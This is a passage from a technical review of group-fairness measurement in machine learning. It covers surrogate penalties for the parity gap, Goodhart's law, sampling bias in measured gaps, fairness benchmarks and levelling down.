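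Khatti and colleagues try to make the surrogate itself accurate. They use a smoothed step that stays between 0 and 1, and impose a hard limit on its gap. Such a surrogate is reliable when every value lies within a small distance γ of 0 or 1, because it then almost equals the decision. Their theorem says that the decision gap cannot exceed the surrogate gap plus γ, but this limit is slightly too low. Suppose everyone in group A has a surrogate value of 0.6, while a third of group B have 1 and the rest have 0.4. The averages are equal and γ is 0.4, but the selection rates are 100% and 33%. The correct limit is

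(surrogate gap + γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

which is 0.67 in this example. The correction hardly matters in the cases they have in mind. With a surrogate gap of 0.01 and γ of 0.05, the limit is 0.063 instead of 0.060.

A steeper surrogate pushes more values towards 0 or 1, but it also brings back the original difficulty. Yao and colleagues warn that a very steep curve has almost no gradient away from the boundary. Khatti and colleagues, however, did not find training harder with steeper curves, and their results improved.

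### A penalty and an adversary on the same data

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a four-layer neural network to see how common methods perform on several measures of parity. One version had no fairness adjustment, one had a penalty on the score gap, and one had an adversary that saw the scores. These are the averages over ten splits of the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive attribute:

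| Version | Accuracy | Score gap (points) | Decision gap (points) | Density area × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 85.52% | 25.93 | 21.84 | 98.62 |
| Score-gap penalty | 85.03% | 1.30 | 15.58 | 80.62 |
| Adversary | 76.34% | 0.56 | 0.31 | 87.92 |

The penalty cut the score gap by 95%, the decision gap by 29%, and the distance between the two density curves by 18%. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, but that is less impressive given that most of the decision gap remained. A model can shrink the score gap without changing any decisions by raising many women's scores from, say, 0.05 to 0.20, which increases their average but leaves them below the threshold of 0.5.

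The adversary nearly eliminated both gaps, but the network's accuracy was barely above the 75.4% achieved by predicting a low income for everyone, according to figures from Sahyouni and colleagues. This version of the network had probably learned something close to that rule. Lohaus and colleagues likewise found that every method that reached parity on this dataset learned nearly constant predictions.

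Han and colleagues concluded that the adversary is better at achieving parity, and that researchers have underestimated the conflict between fairness and accuracy. Their results for predicting income on ACS-Income, a newer census dataset, support this better than results on Adult do. The adversary reduced the decision gap between men and women from 9.14 points to 0.32, while accuracy fell from 81.8% to 78.4%. The penalty reduced the gap to 2.10 points, with an accuracy of 80.9%. A developer could reasonably choose either method. The comparison is also rough, because it uses a single setting for each method and four times as many passes through the data for the adversary.

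### Whether this is Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it from a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy in 1975 to a reformulation by Keith Hoskin, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made popular in 1997. The slogan does not specify how badly the measure must fail, so they define the possibilities formally. They write the measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ:

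M = G + ξ

They then ask what happens to G as M rises towards its maximum. There are four possible outcomes:

- No Goodhart effect: M stays correlated with G, and G reaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation disappears, but G still reaches its maximum.
- Weak: G stays below its maximum.
- Strong: G falls to its minimum.

The outcome depends on how the measure M and the goal G are related at extreme values. If the goal and the discrepancy between M and G are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the effect is benign. If the discrepancy is far more likely than the goal to take extreme values, the highest values of M mostly reflect large discrepancies. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the effect is strong in one such case, where large discrepancies also tend to occur with low values of the goal.

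To apply this to the penalty, let the measure be the score gap and the goal a small decision gap, with both signs reversed so that higher is better. The law requires the score gap to have been a good measure before anyone trained on it. The figures from Han and colleagues make it possible to check this, by comparing the two gaps before and after training with the penalty:

| Dataset and attribute | Score gap, before → after | Decision gap, before → after | Decision gap ÷ score gap, before → after |
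|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 25.93 → 1.30 | 21.84 → 15.58 | 0.8 → 12.0 |
| KDD Census, sex | 5.99 → 0.86 | 4.75 → 1.38 | 0.8 → 1.6 |
| KDD Census, race | 3.73 → 0.78 | 2.64 → 1.61 | 0.7 → 2.1 |
| ACS-Income, sex | 7.97 → 1.60 | 9.14 → 2.10 | 1.1 → 1.3 |
| ACS-Income, race | 7.47 → 1.66 | 9.57 → 3.11 | 1.3 → 1.9 |
| ACS-Employment, sex | 6.73 → 0.39 | 5.49 → 1.02 | 0.8 → 2.6 |

Before training with the penalty, the decision gap was between 0.7 and 1.3 times the score gap, so the score gap was a fair guide to it. After training, the score gap understated the decision gap in every case, by a factor of twelve on Adult. The law therefore describes what happened to the score gap as a measure, though the effect was slight on ACS-Income by sex. The ratios after training are imprecise because the score gaps they divide by are very small.

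Training to shrink the score gap also shrank the decision gap in all six cases, by more than two thirds in four of them. Adult looks most like the weak form of the law, in which the goal improves but stops well short of its best value. The match is only approximate, because the formal definitions describe behavior in the limit and each row of the table has only two points.

Using a surrogate such as the score gap to make a model fairer assumes that the surrogate tracks the decision gap, that the decision gap tracks parity, and that parity tracks fairness. Training can fail if any of these assumptions is wrong. A more accurate surrogate helps only when the first is wrong. It doesn't help a model that has a small gap at one threshold and large gaps at others, or a model that fully meets parity when parity was the wrong aim.

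### When the gap misses parity

Both gaps can become small while the scores still depend on the group. On ACS-Employment, the penalty left a score gap of 0.39 points and a decision gap of 1.02 points, which most researchers would accept. But the cumulative area, the average decision gap over all thresholds, was still 3.30 points, down from 7.12. The area was almost the same as the score gap before training but more than eight times as large afterward, so the score gap had also become a worse measure of parity in the scores.

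Separate thresholds can do more damage because they act on the decision gap at only one point. When Jiang and colleagues equalised selection rates at a threshold of 0.5 in the Bank Marketing data, the average disparity over all thresholds nearly tripled. If the bank wanted parity in its scores, this left it further from parity than before, a worse result than any the penalty produced.

The natural remedy is to train on the whole distribution. Han and colleagues note that gradient methods can reduce the density and cumulative areas, but they left this for later work. Jiang and colleagues had already trained logistic regression with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance, which equals the cumulative area for two groups.

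### When parity misses fairness

Weerts and colleagues argue that anyone who enforces a fairness measure through training assumes that the measure is an exception to Goodhart's law. Their argument does not depend on surrogates, so it applies even to a model that meets parity exactly.

Two groups' outcomes may differ because unjust circumstances kept people from developing their abilities, because the data measure one group wrongly, or because the model works less well for one group. In some of these situations, equal selection rates can be a reasonable measure of fairness, given further assumptions, such as that the groups are equally qualified despite biased records and that everyone selected benefits. A training program contains none of these assumptions and searches for the most accurate model with equal selection rates, whatever made the rates unequal.

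In one of their examples, enforcing parity works. An employer selects candidates with a model trained on staff appraisals, and biased managers have lowered the appraisals of everyone in one group by about the same amount. Lowering that group's threshold by that amount undoes the bias, so the employer holds both groups to the same real standard even though their thresholds differ.

Shrinking the gap can also lead to unnecessary treatment. Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose patients for preventive treatment with severe side effects. The disease is equally common in both groups, but members of group A more often have no symptoms, so the model misses more of them. Of the 10,000 people in group A, 1,000 have the disease. The model selects 5% of group A and 8% of group B, and everyone it selects has the disease. To match group B's rate, the hospital would have to treat another 300 people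 from group A, with no evidence about which of them are ill. Of the 9,500 people in group A not yet selected, 500 have the disease, so about 16 of the extra 300 would need the treatment and 284 would not.

This example fits Goodhart's law closely. Before the hospital enforced parity, the gap of three percentage points was useful evidence that the model was missing cases in group A. Enforcing parity removed the gap and that evidence without making the model any better at finding the disease. The hospital would have done better to treat the gap as a reason to look for a better test.

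Weerts and colleagues also object to how developers enforce such measures. Separate thresholds seem to hold people to different standards, which is hard to justify unless they correct a known bias. Hardt and colleagues' method may also choose between two thresholds at random, mainly to achieve equalized odds, so two identical applicants can get different decisions. A badly calibrated model may be wrong about which cases are borderline, which weakens the defense that the random choice affects only those cases. The method also doesn't limit the range of "borderline" scores, which in the worst case could cover a whole group.

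These simplified examples show that enforcing parity can defeat its purpose, but not how often it does. The appraisal example also suggests that enforcing parity can work when the developer knows what caused the difference and the adjustment corrects exactly that. Weerts and colleagues doubt that developers usually know this much, and question whether developers have the authority to decide what a just distribution is.

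### What recent penalties aim at and what their results measure

Recent methods often train on one quantity and report another. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, propose a penalty that compares the groups' whole score distributions, p and q:

−log [ (∫ p q)² ÷ (∫ p² × ∫ q²) ]

It is zero only if the distributions are the same, so in principle it avoids the weakness of the score gap. But the main results report two simple gaps, one for demographic parity and one for equal opportunity. These are some of the results for Adult by sex:

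| Penalty | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Difference in average scores | 82.4% | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| Mutual information | 81.8% | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The new penalty has the largest parity gap of the three and does better only on the other measures. Training for parity with the simplest penalty more than doubled the equal opportunity gap, so it would have made the model worse for a developer who wanted it to recognise people with high incomes equally often in both groups.

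This result is unsurprising because more men than women in Adult have high incomes. If an informative model selects men and women at the same rate, men must have a lower true positive rate, a lower false positive rate, or both. The equal opportunity gap has probably changed direction, which its absolute value does not show. When Liu and colleagues used race instead of sex, all the penalties they tested reduced both gaps on Adult, so training for parity does not always conflict with equal opportunity.

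It is also unclear what the parity column measures. Liu and colleagues define the gap in terms of predictions and mention that researchers sometimes convert these into decisions first. If Liu and colleagues did not convert them, the 1.3-point gap is the quantity that the simplest penalty was designed to reduce. If they did, the same type of penalty worked far better than in the experiment by Han and colleagues, where it left a gap of 15.6 points. A larger penalty weight could explain the difference, since accuracy fell by 3.2 points in Liu's experiment and by 0.5 in Han's.

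The method of Sahyouni and colleagues does not train for parity at all. It rewards a model for being accurate and for being equally accurate in every group:

(average accuracy − chance accuracy) ÷ (1 − chance accuracy) × (1 − spread between groups ÷ largest possible spread)

This need not reduce the parity gap, although they expected it to do so by also removing information about the group. A lender with perfect foresight would score the maximum of 1 on this measure, because it would be 100% accurate in both groups, but its selection rates would be 60% and 40%.

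Sahyouni and colleagues' results on Adult show the conflict between parity and their own measure, which their loss was meant to maximise. Among the settings they list for the main version of the method, the one that scored highest on their measure (0.632) had a parity gap of 0.265, while the one that scored lowest (0.593) had a gap of 0.185. With a very large weight on equal accuracy, the gap was 18.6% lower than that of the best adversarial method they tested, but their measure got worse as this weight increased, so they could report success on parity only by accepting a lower score on their own measure.

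Unbounded surrogates also remain in use. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) trains classifiers on COMPAS under a limit on the ratio of the groups' selection rates. Because that limit is not convex, it replaces each person's contribution to the selection rate with a convex surrogate, in one version

log₄(1 + e^t)

At the boundary this is 0.5, as it should be, but at t = 5 one approval counts as 3.6. The experiment compares how quickly two optimisation methods converge on the surrogate problem. That is a reasonable test of an optimiser, but a method that converges quickly may still produce very unequal selection rates.

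## Chance differences and comparisons between papers

Researchers usually measure a model's gap on a test set, a sample of records kept out of training. Test sets are often small, so two equally fair models can show gaps several percentage points apart by chance. Papers also differ in how they prepare the data and in how many people their models select. Small differences between published gaps are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

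### A measured gap when the true gap is zero

Suppose a model selects exactly 70% of each of two groups in the population at large. A researcher tests it on 300 records, 207 from one group and 93 from the other, which are roughly the numbers of men and women in a 30% sample of the German credit data. The selection rates in the sample will differ a little from 70%, and from each other. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance difference, is

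√(0.7 × 0.3 × (1/207 + 1/93)) ≈ 0.057

If the chance differences follow a bell curve, the average absolute gap is

0.057 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.046

Even if the model has no true gap, the researcher will therefore measure a gap of 4.6 percentage points on average. In about 8% of samples, the measured gap will exceed the conventional limit of 0.1 (10 percentage points). A measured gap of exactly zero is very unlikely, because groups of 207 and 93 people can have equal selection rates only if the model selects none, a third, two thirds or all of the people in both. This happens in about one sample in 400.

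The absolute value causes the upward bias. Signed gaps average out to the true gap over many samples, because those that favour one group cancel those that favour the other. Absolute gaps are never negative, so they cannot cancel. Repeating the test ten times and averaging the absolute gaps would still give about 0.046. The bias is largest near parity, as these averages show for a standard error of 0.057:

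| True gap | Average measured gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046 |
| 0.05 | 0.062 |
| 0.10 | 0.102 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 |

This is a problem for research on fairness methods because successful methods all have true gaps near zero, where measured gaps are least useful for telling them apart.

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) proves that the average absolute error of an unbiased estimate cannot exceed its standard error. More data reduces the standard error only slowly, so cutting the average chance gap from 4.6 points to 0.46 would take 30,000 records instead of 300.

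Sampling error matters only when the sample represents a larger population. The lender's gap of 0.20 is exact for its 1,000 applicants. As an estimate for future applicants, it has a standard error of 0.031, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.26.

### Correcting the bias

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, divided 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 equal groups and computed six common summaries of the differences between them, including the largest pairwise gap. All six were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model can therefore seem to treat speakers of different languages more unequally than people of different ages just because the data include 40 languages and only 15 age groups.

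They recommend measuring disparity by the variance of the groups' rates, because its bias has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

The analyst can estimate the last term from the data and subtract it. With two groups, the variance is half the squared gap, so the correction amounts to subtracting the squared standard error from the squared gap. In the example with 300 records, a measured gap of 0.10 becomes

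√(0.10² − 0.057²) ≈ 0.082

A measured gap of 0.046 would make the corrected variance under the square root negative, and Lum and colleagues replace negative variances with zero. The corrected variance is unbiased before this replacement, but the replacement and the square root both bring back some bias.

Confidence intervals need a further correction. Analysts often compute them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the data they already have, with replacement, and seeing how much the result varies. Each new sample contains the chance variation of the original data plus some of its own, so subtracting the squared standard error once is not enough. Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice as much. They tested 95% intervals on 1,000 simulated datasets with 100 groups each and counted how often the intervals contained the true variance:

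| Groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal rates | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal rates | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal rates | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal rates | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups had identical rates, the ordinary intervals indicated a disparity every time. Lum and colleagues then trained a model on the Adult census data and compared five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates, but the doubly corrected ones included zero. The correction mattered most for these rates, which depend only on the minority of people with high incomes. Selection rates are usually less noisy because they use everyone in the group.

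### Intervals and tests for the gap

Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, complained that researchers often use fairness measures "as a score without statistical control". They derived confidence intervals for several measures and applied them to the selection-rate ratio on the Adult dataset.

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) developed a test for the gap. For large groups, they divide the gap by its standard error, much as in the t test from which Kamiran and Calders took only the numerator. When any count of selected or refused people is below 30, they switch to a Bayesian method, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and uses the data to estimate which gaps are plausible.

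On 20 random splits of the COMPAS data into training and test sets, one small group's measured gap exceeded a fixed limit of 0.1 about half the time, so an auditor's verdict would have depended on the split. The test gave the same answer in all 20 splits. The fixed limit also missed real disparities. For example, one large group in the Adult data had a gap below 0.1 that was too big to be due to chance.

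Some groups are too small for the test to show that a model disadvantages them, even if the model refuses every member. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model refuses 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members for the test to show this.

However, a significance test is a poor replacement for a limit on the gap's size. With half a million people in each group, a difference of 0.2 percentage points can be statistically significant, although few people would care about it. A small group may face a serious disparity that the test cannot confirm. An interval is more informative than the test's result. In the example with 300 records, a measured gap of 0.10 has an interval from about −0.01 to 0.21, which includes both parity and a gap twice the conventional limit.

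Whether to act on such a result also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a rule for deciding whether to fix the model, monitor it, collect more data or do nothing. The rule is based on the size of the gap, the probability that it exceeds a chosen limit, the width of its interval and the number of relevant people in the group. In simulations with gaps in true positive rates, decisions made with this rule led to 19.2% lower losses on average than decisions based on the size of the gap alone. The reduction in practice would depend on the actual losses from false alarms and missed disparities, which an organisation would have to estimate.

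### Variation between training runs

A larger test set does not remove all the chance variation, because the model also depends on which cases it learned from. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 logistic regression models on different samples of the same COMPAS training data. All 100 made the same prediction for one defendant but were evenly split on another, so the second defendant's prediction depended on which sample the model was trained on.

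One measure of chance differences between models is the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a person. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, this probability was below 0.7 for about half of the defendants in the COMPAS test set. For nearly a quarter, it was about 0.5, the same as if each model had decided by coin toss.

Differences in error rates between groups also varied a lot from model to model. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the difference in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants averaged 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so a researcher who trained one model might find almost no disparity or a noticeable one. Cooper and colleagues combined 101 models and withheld a prediction when too many of them disagreed. Error rates were then nearly equal across groups on most of the common benchmarks, except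 Adult, without any fairness method. They concluded that comparing a handful of models is unreliable and that much of the unfairness in earlier experiments may have been variation between models.

The second conclusion does not easily apply to the demographic parity gap. Cooper and colleagues compared error rates, and the abstentions removed many of the hardest cases. Averaging over models will not remove a difference in selection rates that comes from different base rates.

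### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) built the Fair Fairness Benchmark (*FFB*) to compare methods under identical conditions. Earlier papers had prepared the same datasets differently, and their reported accuracies on Adult differed by up to 17 percentage points. The benchmark prepares all the data with one procedure and covers 14 datasets of tables and images and seven methods that intervene during training. Three of the methods penalise differences in average scores, two penalise statistical dependence between predictions and group, and two use an adversary. The project took 45,079 experiments.

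The first step was to check whether ordinary models had a gap to reduce. These are some of the results for models without any fairness method, with the standard deviation over ten runs:

| Dataset and attribute | Gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.67 ± 0.69 |
| COMPAS, race | 16.83 ± 3.48 |
| German credit, age | 12.20 ± 6.02 |
| ACS-Income, sex | 9.10 ± 0.31 |
| German credit, sex | 7.36 ± 4.35 |
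| KDD Census, race | 1.35 ± 1.17 |
| ACS-Employment, sex | 0.60 ± 0.20 |
| ACS-Mobility, sex | 0.18 ± 0.17 |

Some of these datasets can't be used to rank methods by the parity gap. On ACS-Mobility, which records whether people moved house, the gap is almost zero to begin with. On German credit, the gap between men and women varies so much that a method could halve it by luck. Even a model with perfect parity would show an average gap of 4.6 ± 3.4 points on test sets like the one with 300 records, so much of the 7.36-point gap could be due to chance. The gaps on Adult and COMPAS are far too large to be explained that way.

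On the suitable datasets, HSIC gave the best compromise between accuracy and parity. HSIC is a penalty based on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which measures statistical dependence of any form. It did especially well on tabular data and less well on images, and few researchers had used it as a baseline before. Adversarial debiasing was the least predictable method. Its results were scattered, and changing the weight on fairness did not reliably change the parity gap.

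The gap also fluctuated more than accuracy during training, so a paper's result can depend on when the researchers stopped training. Han and colleagues got stable results by gradually reducing the step size and stopping once it fell below a fixed value.

A benchmark's figures are not comparable with those of other papers just because it tests all its methods under the same conditions. For models trained on Adult without any fairness method, the gap between men and women was 18.9 points in a paper by Kamishima and colleagues, 21.8 in *Retiring ΔDP* and 16.7 in the benchmark, although all three models were about 85% accurate. On ACS-Employment, the gap was 5.5 points in *Retiring ΔDP* and 0.6 in the benchmark. Chance is an unlikely explanation in datasets this large, so the papers probably used different models or prepared the data differently. A method that brought the gap on Adult down to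 16.7 points would be a 5.1-point improvement on the model in *Retiring ΔDP* but no improvement on the one in the benchmark.

### Newer benchmarks

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, tested a different set of seven methods on many more datasets. They created 136 scenarios from 44 datasets by varying the sensitive attributes. In each scenario, they ran every method and an untreated logistic regression five times, for a total of 5,440 models.

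No method was consistently best. Three, including adversarial debiasing, tended to rank well, but their ranks varied considerably between scenarios. Many interventions changed the measured accuracy or fairness by 0.01 or less, so they had practically no effect. The results depended partly on how well the other features predicted the sensitive attribute. Simson and colleagues found that this helped to predict every method's effect on equalized odds, while differences in base rates mattered for only some methods.

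These results make it risky to generalize from the earlier ranking, but they do not overturn it, because HSIC was not among the seven methods. Simson and colleagues also included methods that act before or after training, which the Fair Fairness Benchmark leaves out. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) introduces a separate benchmark for methods that change the data before training.

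Some researchers now prompt large language models to make predictions from tables. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) reports that conventional methods for reducing bias consistently outperformed those designed for language models on real tabular datasets.

### Models that select different numbers of people

Two gaps can also be incomparable when one model selects more people than the other, since a gap can shrink just because all the selection rates fall.

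Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, demonstrated this by moving the threshold of a single model trained on Adult. The gap shrank towards zero as the model selected almost nobody or almost everybody, while its ranking of people stayed the same. The normalised gap that she recommends corrects for this. Its denominator, the largest gap possible at the same overall selection rate, is the smaller of

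overall selection rate ÷ favoured group's share of the population

and

overall refusal rate ÷ other group's share of the population

If the lender halved its approval rates to 25% for group A and 15% for group B, its gap would fall from 0.20 to 0.10. The largest possible gap would also halve, from 0.70 to 0.35, so the normalised gap would stay at 0.29.

On Adult, this changes the verdict on several models. "Massaged" labels are training labels that she had altered with the method of Kamiran and Calders:

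| Model | People selected | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 24.7% | – | 19.9 | 54.4% |
| Naive Bayes, with sex | 15.4% | 81.9% | 13.5 | 59.7% |
| Naive Bayes, without sex | 14.4% | 81.4% | 10.9 | 51.3% |
| Naive Bayes, massaged labels | 15.4% | 81.5% | 6.8 | 29.7% |
| Logistic regression, massaged labels | 22.1% | 83.5% | 6.9 | 21.3% |

The first naive Bayes model has a smaller gap than the recorded outcomes (13.5 points, compared with 19.9), but it also selects far fewer people, and its normalised gap is higher than that of the data. The last two models have almost the same gap, but logistic regression selects more people and has a much lower normalised gap.

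Accuracy needs a similar adjustment. On Adult, someone who labelled 24.7% of people as high earners at random would be right about 63% of the time, compared with about 75% for labelling nobody as a high earner. Selecting fewer people therefore raises the accuracy that takes no skill and shrinks the gap as well. Žliobaitė recommends Cohen's kappa, which measures how far a model improves on random guessing at the same selection rate:

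(accuracy − random accuracy) ÷ (1 − random accuracy)

A simpler solution is to make every model in a comparison select the same share of people. The ordinary gap and accuracy can then be compared across models, and the test resembles a real decision with a fixed number of loans or places. Normalisation is less useful for describing what a decision-maker has done, because it hides the number of people affected.

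### What a ranking by the gap rewards

Papers on fairness methods typically compare a new method with older ones by their gaps at similar accuracy. This practice favours methods that train directly on the reported measure. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues on Adult, for instance, the penalty on average scores ranks above the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty by the parity gap but below it by the equal opportunity gap.

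The choice of measure determines which datasets seem worth studying. In the Fair Fairness Benchmark, ACS-Employment had a parity gap between men and women of only 0.60 points, but its disparity in equalized odds was 10.77 ± 0.20, which is large and very stable. A researcher who checked only the parity gap would conclude that the dataset had no fairness problem.

*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) reports that a new method had the lowest equalized-odds gap on German credit, 0.120, and counts how often each method came first on various measures. In the Fair Fairness Benchmark, models trained on the same dataset without any fairness method had an equalized-odds gap by sex of 14.45 ± 11.55 points, so first place on German credit may mean little. On COMPAS, several methods tied with a gap of 0.023 but differed considerably on a second measure, which compares the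 explanations for a model's predictions across groups. The new method was designed to improve that second measure.

Selecting the result with the smallest gap also favors lucky results. Suppose ten teams each develop a method with perfect parity and test it on their own sample of 300 records like the one above. The average gap would be 0.046, but the smallest of the ten would typically be about 0.005. The team with that result would seem to have a gap about 90% below the average, although all ten methods are equally fair. A single team can get the same effect by trying ten random seeds and reporting only the smallest gap.

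Averaging over several seeds helps but does not settle which method is best. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* reports standard deviations over five seeds but warns that they show how stable a method is and do not justify calling one method better than another when the methods' ranges overlap. It is more informative to run both methods on the same splits and compare their results on each one.

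*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) presents the largest challenge to published rankings. Hundreds of papers had claimed to improve on the 2016 method of adjusting a finished model's decisions by group. Cruz and Hardt evaluated thousands of models on tabular data and found that applying the old method to the most accurate model available matched or beat every alternative they could test. They attribute the earlier claims partly to two mistakes. Some papers compared methods built on different underlying models, so the effect of a better model could be mistaken for the effect of a better fairness method. Others compared methods that had enforced fairness to different degrees. Their experiments tested methods for equalising error rates, but both mistakes are just as easy to make when comparing selection rates.

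## Models that close the gap and leave people worse off

A model can have a gap of zero while it refuses everyone, picks people at random, or selects less accurately in one group than in the other. The gap compares only the two groups' selection rates, so it doesn't show which people the model selects, or whether parity came from raising the lower rate or cutting the higher one.

### Four policies with a gap of zero

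Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the lender can tell exactly who would repay whenever it examines the applications. Each of these policies has a gap of zero:

| Policy | Approved in A (would repay) | Approved in B (would repay) | True positive rates, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0% and 0% |
| Draw lots for 42% of each group | 252 (151) | 168 (67) | 42% and 42% |
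| Best 252 in A, random 168 in B | 252 (252) | 168 (67) | 70% and 42% |
| Best 252 in A, best 168 in B | 252 (252) | 168 (160) | 70% and 100% |

Refusing everyone turns away 520 people who would have repaid. Training can produce a similar result. The adversarially trained model on Adult was barely more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone. Equal opportunity does not rule out the first two policies either, since each has equal true positive rates across groups. The absolute gap in true positive rates is about the same for the third policy (28 points) as for the fourth (30 points), although only the third treats group B carelessly.

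*Fairness Through Awareness*, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, describes a hostile and a careless version of the third policy. In the hostile version, an employer picks unqualified members of a group so that their failure will seem to justify rejecting the group later. In the careless version, a firm whose interview numbers are audited invites enough minority candidates but makes little effort to find the best ones. The lender's records would look much the same in either case. No borrower from group A would default, while 60% of those from group B would. A manager who saw only these figures might conclude that lending to group B was a mistake, even though 160 of its members would have repaid.

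In 2016, Moritz Hardt gave the example of a luxury hotel chain that shows a promotion to wealthy white people, who are likely to visit, and to the same share of less affluent Black people, who are not. Hardt pointed out that this can happen without ill will. If the advertiser has little data about a minority, its model may predict well for the majority but little better than chance for the minority. An advertiser might not notice, because it loses very little when an advertisement reaches the wrong person. A lender probably would, because each default loses six times what a good loan earns, so the 101 defaults in group B would cancel the profit on 606 repaid loans.

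### Levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) discuss levelling down, which means reducing a disparity by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. They trace it to how developers choose models. Any selection rate from 0% to 100% satisfies demographic parity if it is the same for both groups, so developers must use another criterion to choose the rate, usually accuracy.

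Reversing a decision costs the least accuracy when the model is least certain. With a threshold of one half, reversing the decision about a person who would repay with probability p costs, on average,

|2p − 1| correct decisions

Refusing someone in group A with a probability of 0.55 reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.1, and so does approving someone in group B with a probability of 0.45. Approving someone in group B with a probability of 0.20 reduces it by 0.6. The most accurate way to close the gap is therefore to reverse borderline decisions in both groups, which lowers group A's approval rate and raises group B's.

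Our lender would close its 8-point gap by moving from 300 approvals in group A and 120 in group B to 252 and 168. If it has money for only 420 loans, refusing 48 more people in group A lets it approve 48 more in group B. But if it could afford 468 loans, it could approve the extra 48 people in group B and still approve all 300 in group A. Refusing 48 people in group A would then help nobody and would only close the rest of the gap.

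In the main example from Mittelstadt and colleagues, a system that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers first make it flag more Black patients, accepting some false alarms, until going further would reduce accuracy too much. They could then close the rest of the gap by flagging fewer white patients. That would leave more white patients with undetected cancer without helping any Black patients.

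One test of whether ordinary tools behave this way used Fairlearn's introductory example on the Adult data, with deeper decision trees than the original. Enforcing parity raised women's selection rate and lowered men's. A standard fairness report would not have shown this, because it gives only the difference between the two rates.

Their remedy is to replace the limit on the difference with a minimum rate, r, for every group:

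maximise accuracy, subject to selection rate ≥ r in each group

Lowering the higher approval rate does not help the lender meet this constraint. With a minimum approval rate of 42%, the lender would approve 300 people in group A and 168 in group B. Raising the minimum to 50% would increase approvals in group B to 200, leave group A at 300, and reduce the gap to zero.

They compared the two constraints on Adult by adjusting each group's threshold separately. Tightening the parity constraint steadily lowered men's selection rate, while raising the minimum rate increased women's rate until it matched men's and then raised both together. Reaching parity by raising the minimum rate loses more accuracy because it requires reversing higher-confidence decisions. They also tried a compromise that gave women the same selection rate as ordinary parity but left men's decisions unchanged. It was more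 accurate than ordinary parity but didn't close the whole gap.

The trade-off curves come from the training data, and nobody receives anything when a model predicts high income on the Adult dataset, so the example shows the mechanism but not its effect on people. Someone must also choose the minimum, which Mittelstadt and colleagues consider an advantage because it forces a discussion about how much harm is acceptable.

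### When a loss for the better-off group may be justified

They also consider several defences of levelling down. One is that resources may be limited. American colleges have historically spent far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's, and most could not afford to fund women's teams at the same level, so equal funding requires some cuts to men's teams.

This defence works for the lender if it can make only 420 loans. The highest minimum rate it can then guarantee to both groups is 42%, so raising the minimum as far as possible leads to exact parity. The loss to group A is not levelling down by the definition above, because group B gets the loans. The same reasoning applies to jobs and university places, but not to the second step in the cancer example, where missing one patient's tumour does not help to find another's. A model usually contains no information about how many places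 there are, so the developer has to supply that limit.

Another defence is the strict egalitarian view that equality has value in itself, so inequality is bad even when it has no bad effects. By this view, a city that abolished public housing would improve its distribution in at least one respect, since everyone would equally have none. Critics reply that a change can hardly be an improvement if it is better for no one. Most egalitarian philosophers avoid this objection by valuing welfare as well as equality, so they can say that levelling down is better in one way but worse overall. Developers relying on this defence would have to argue that the gain in equality outweighs the loss in their particular case, and Mittelstadt and colleagues find that researchers who publish on fairness methods rarely do.

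Levelling down can also have good or bad indirect effects. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. This treated everyone equally on paper but made clear that the city would rather have no pools than shared ones. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while a dispute over same-sex marriage was in the courts, to help same-sex couples gain the right to marry sooner. A developer could similarly degrade a model on purpose to stop a company from deploying it before it works for everyone. But that is a deliberate and temporary protest, whereas a fairness penalty levels down as a side effect that the developer may never notice.

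### Rewarding features that are typical of a group

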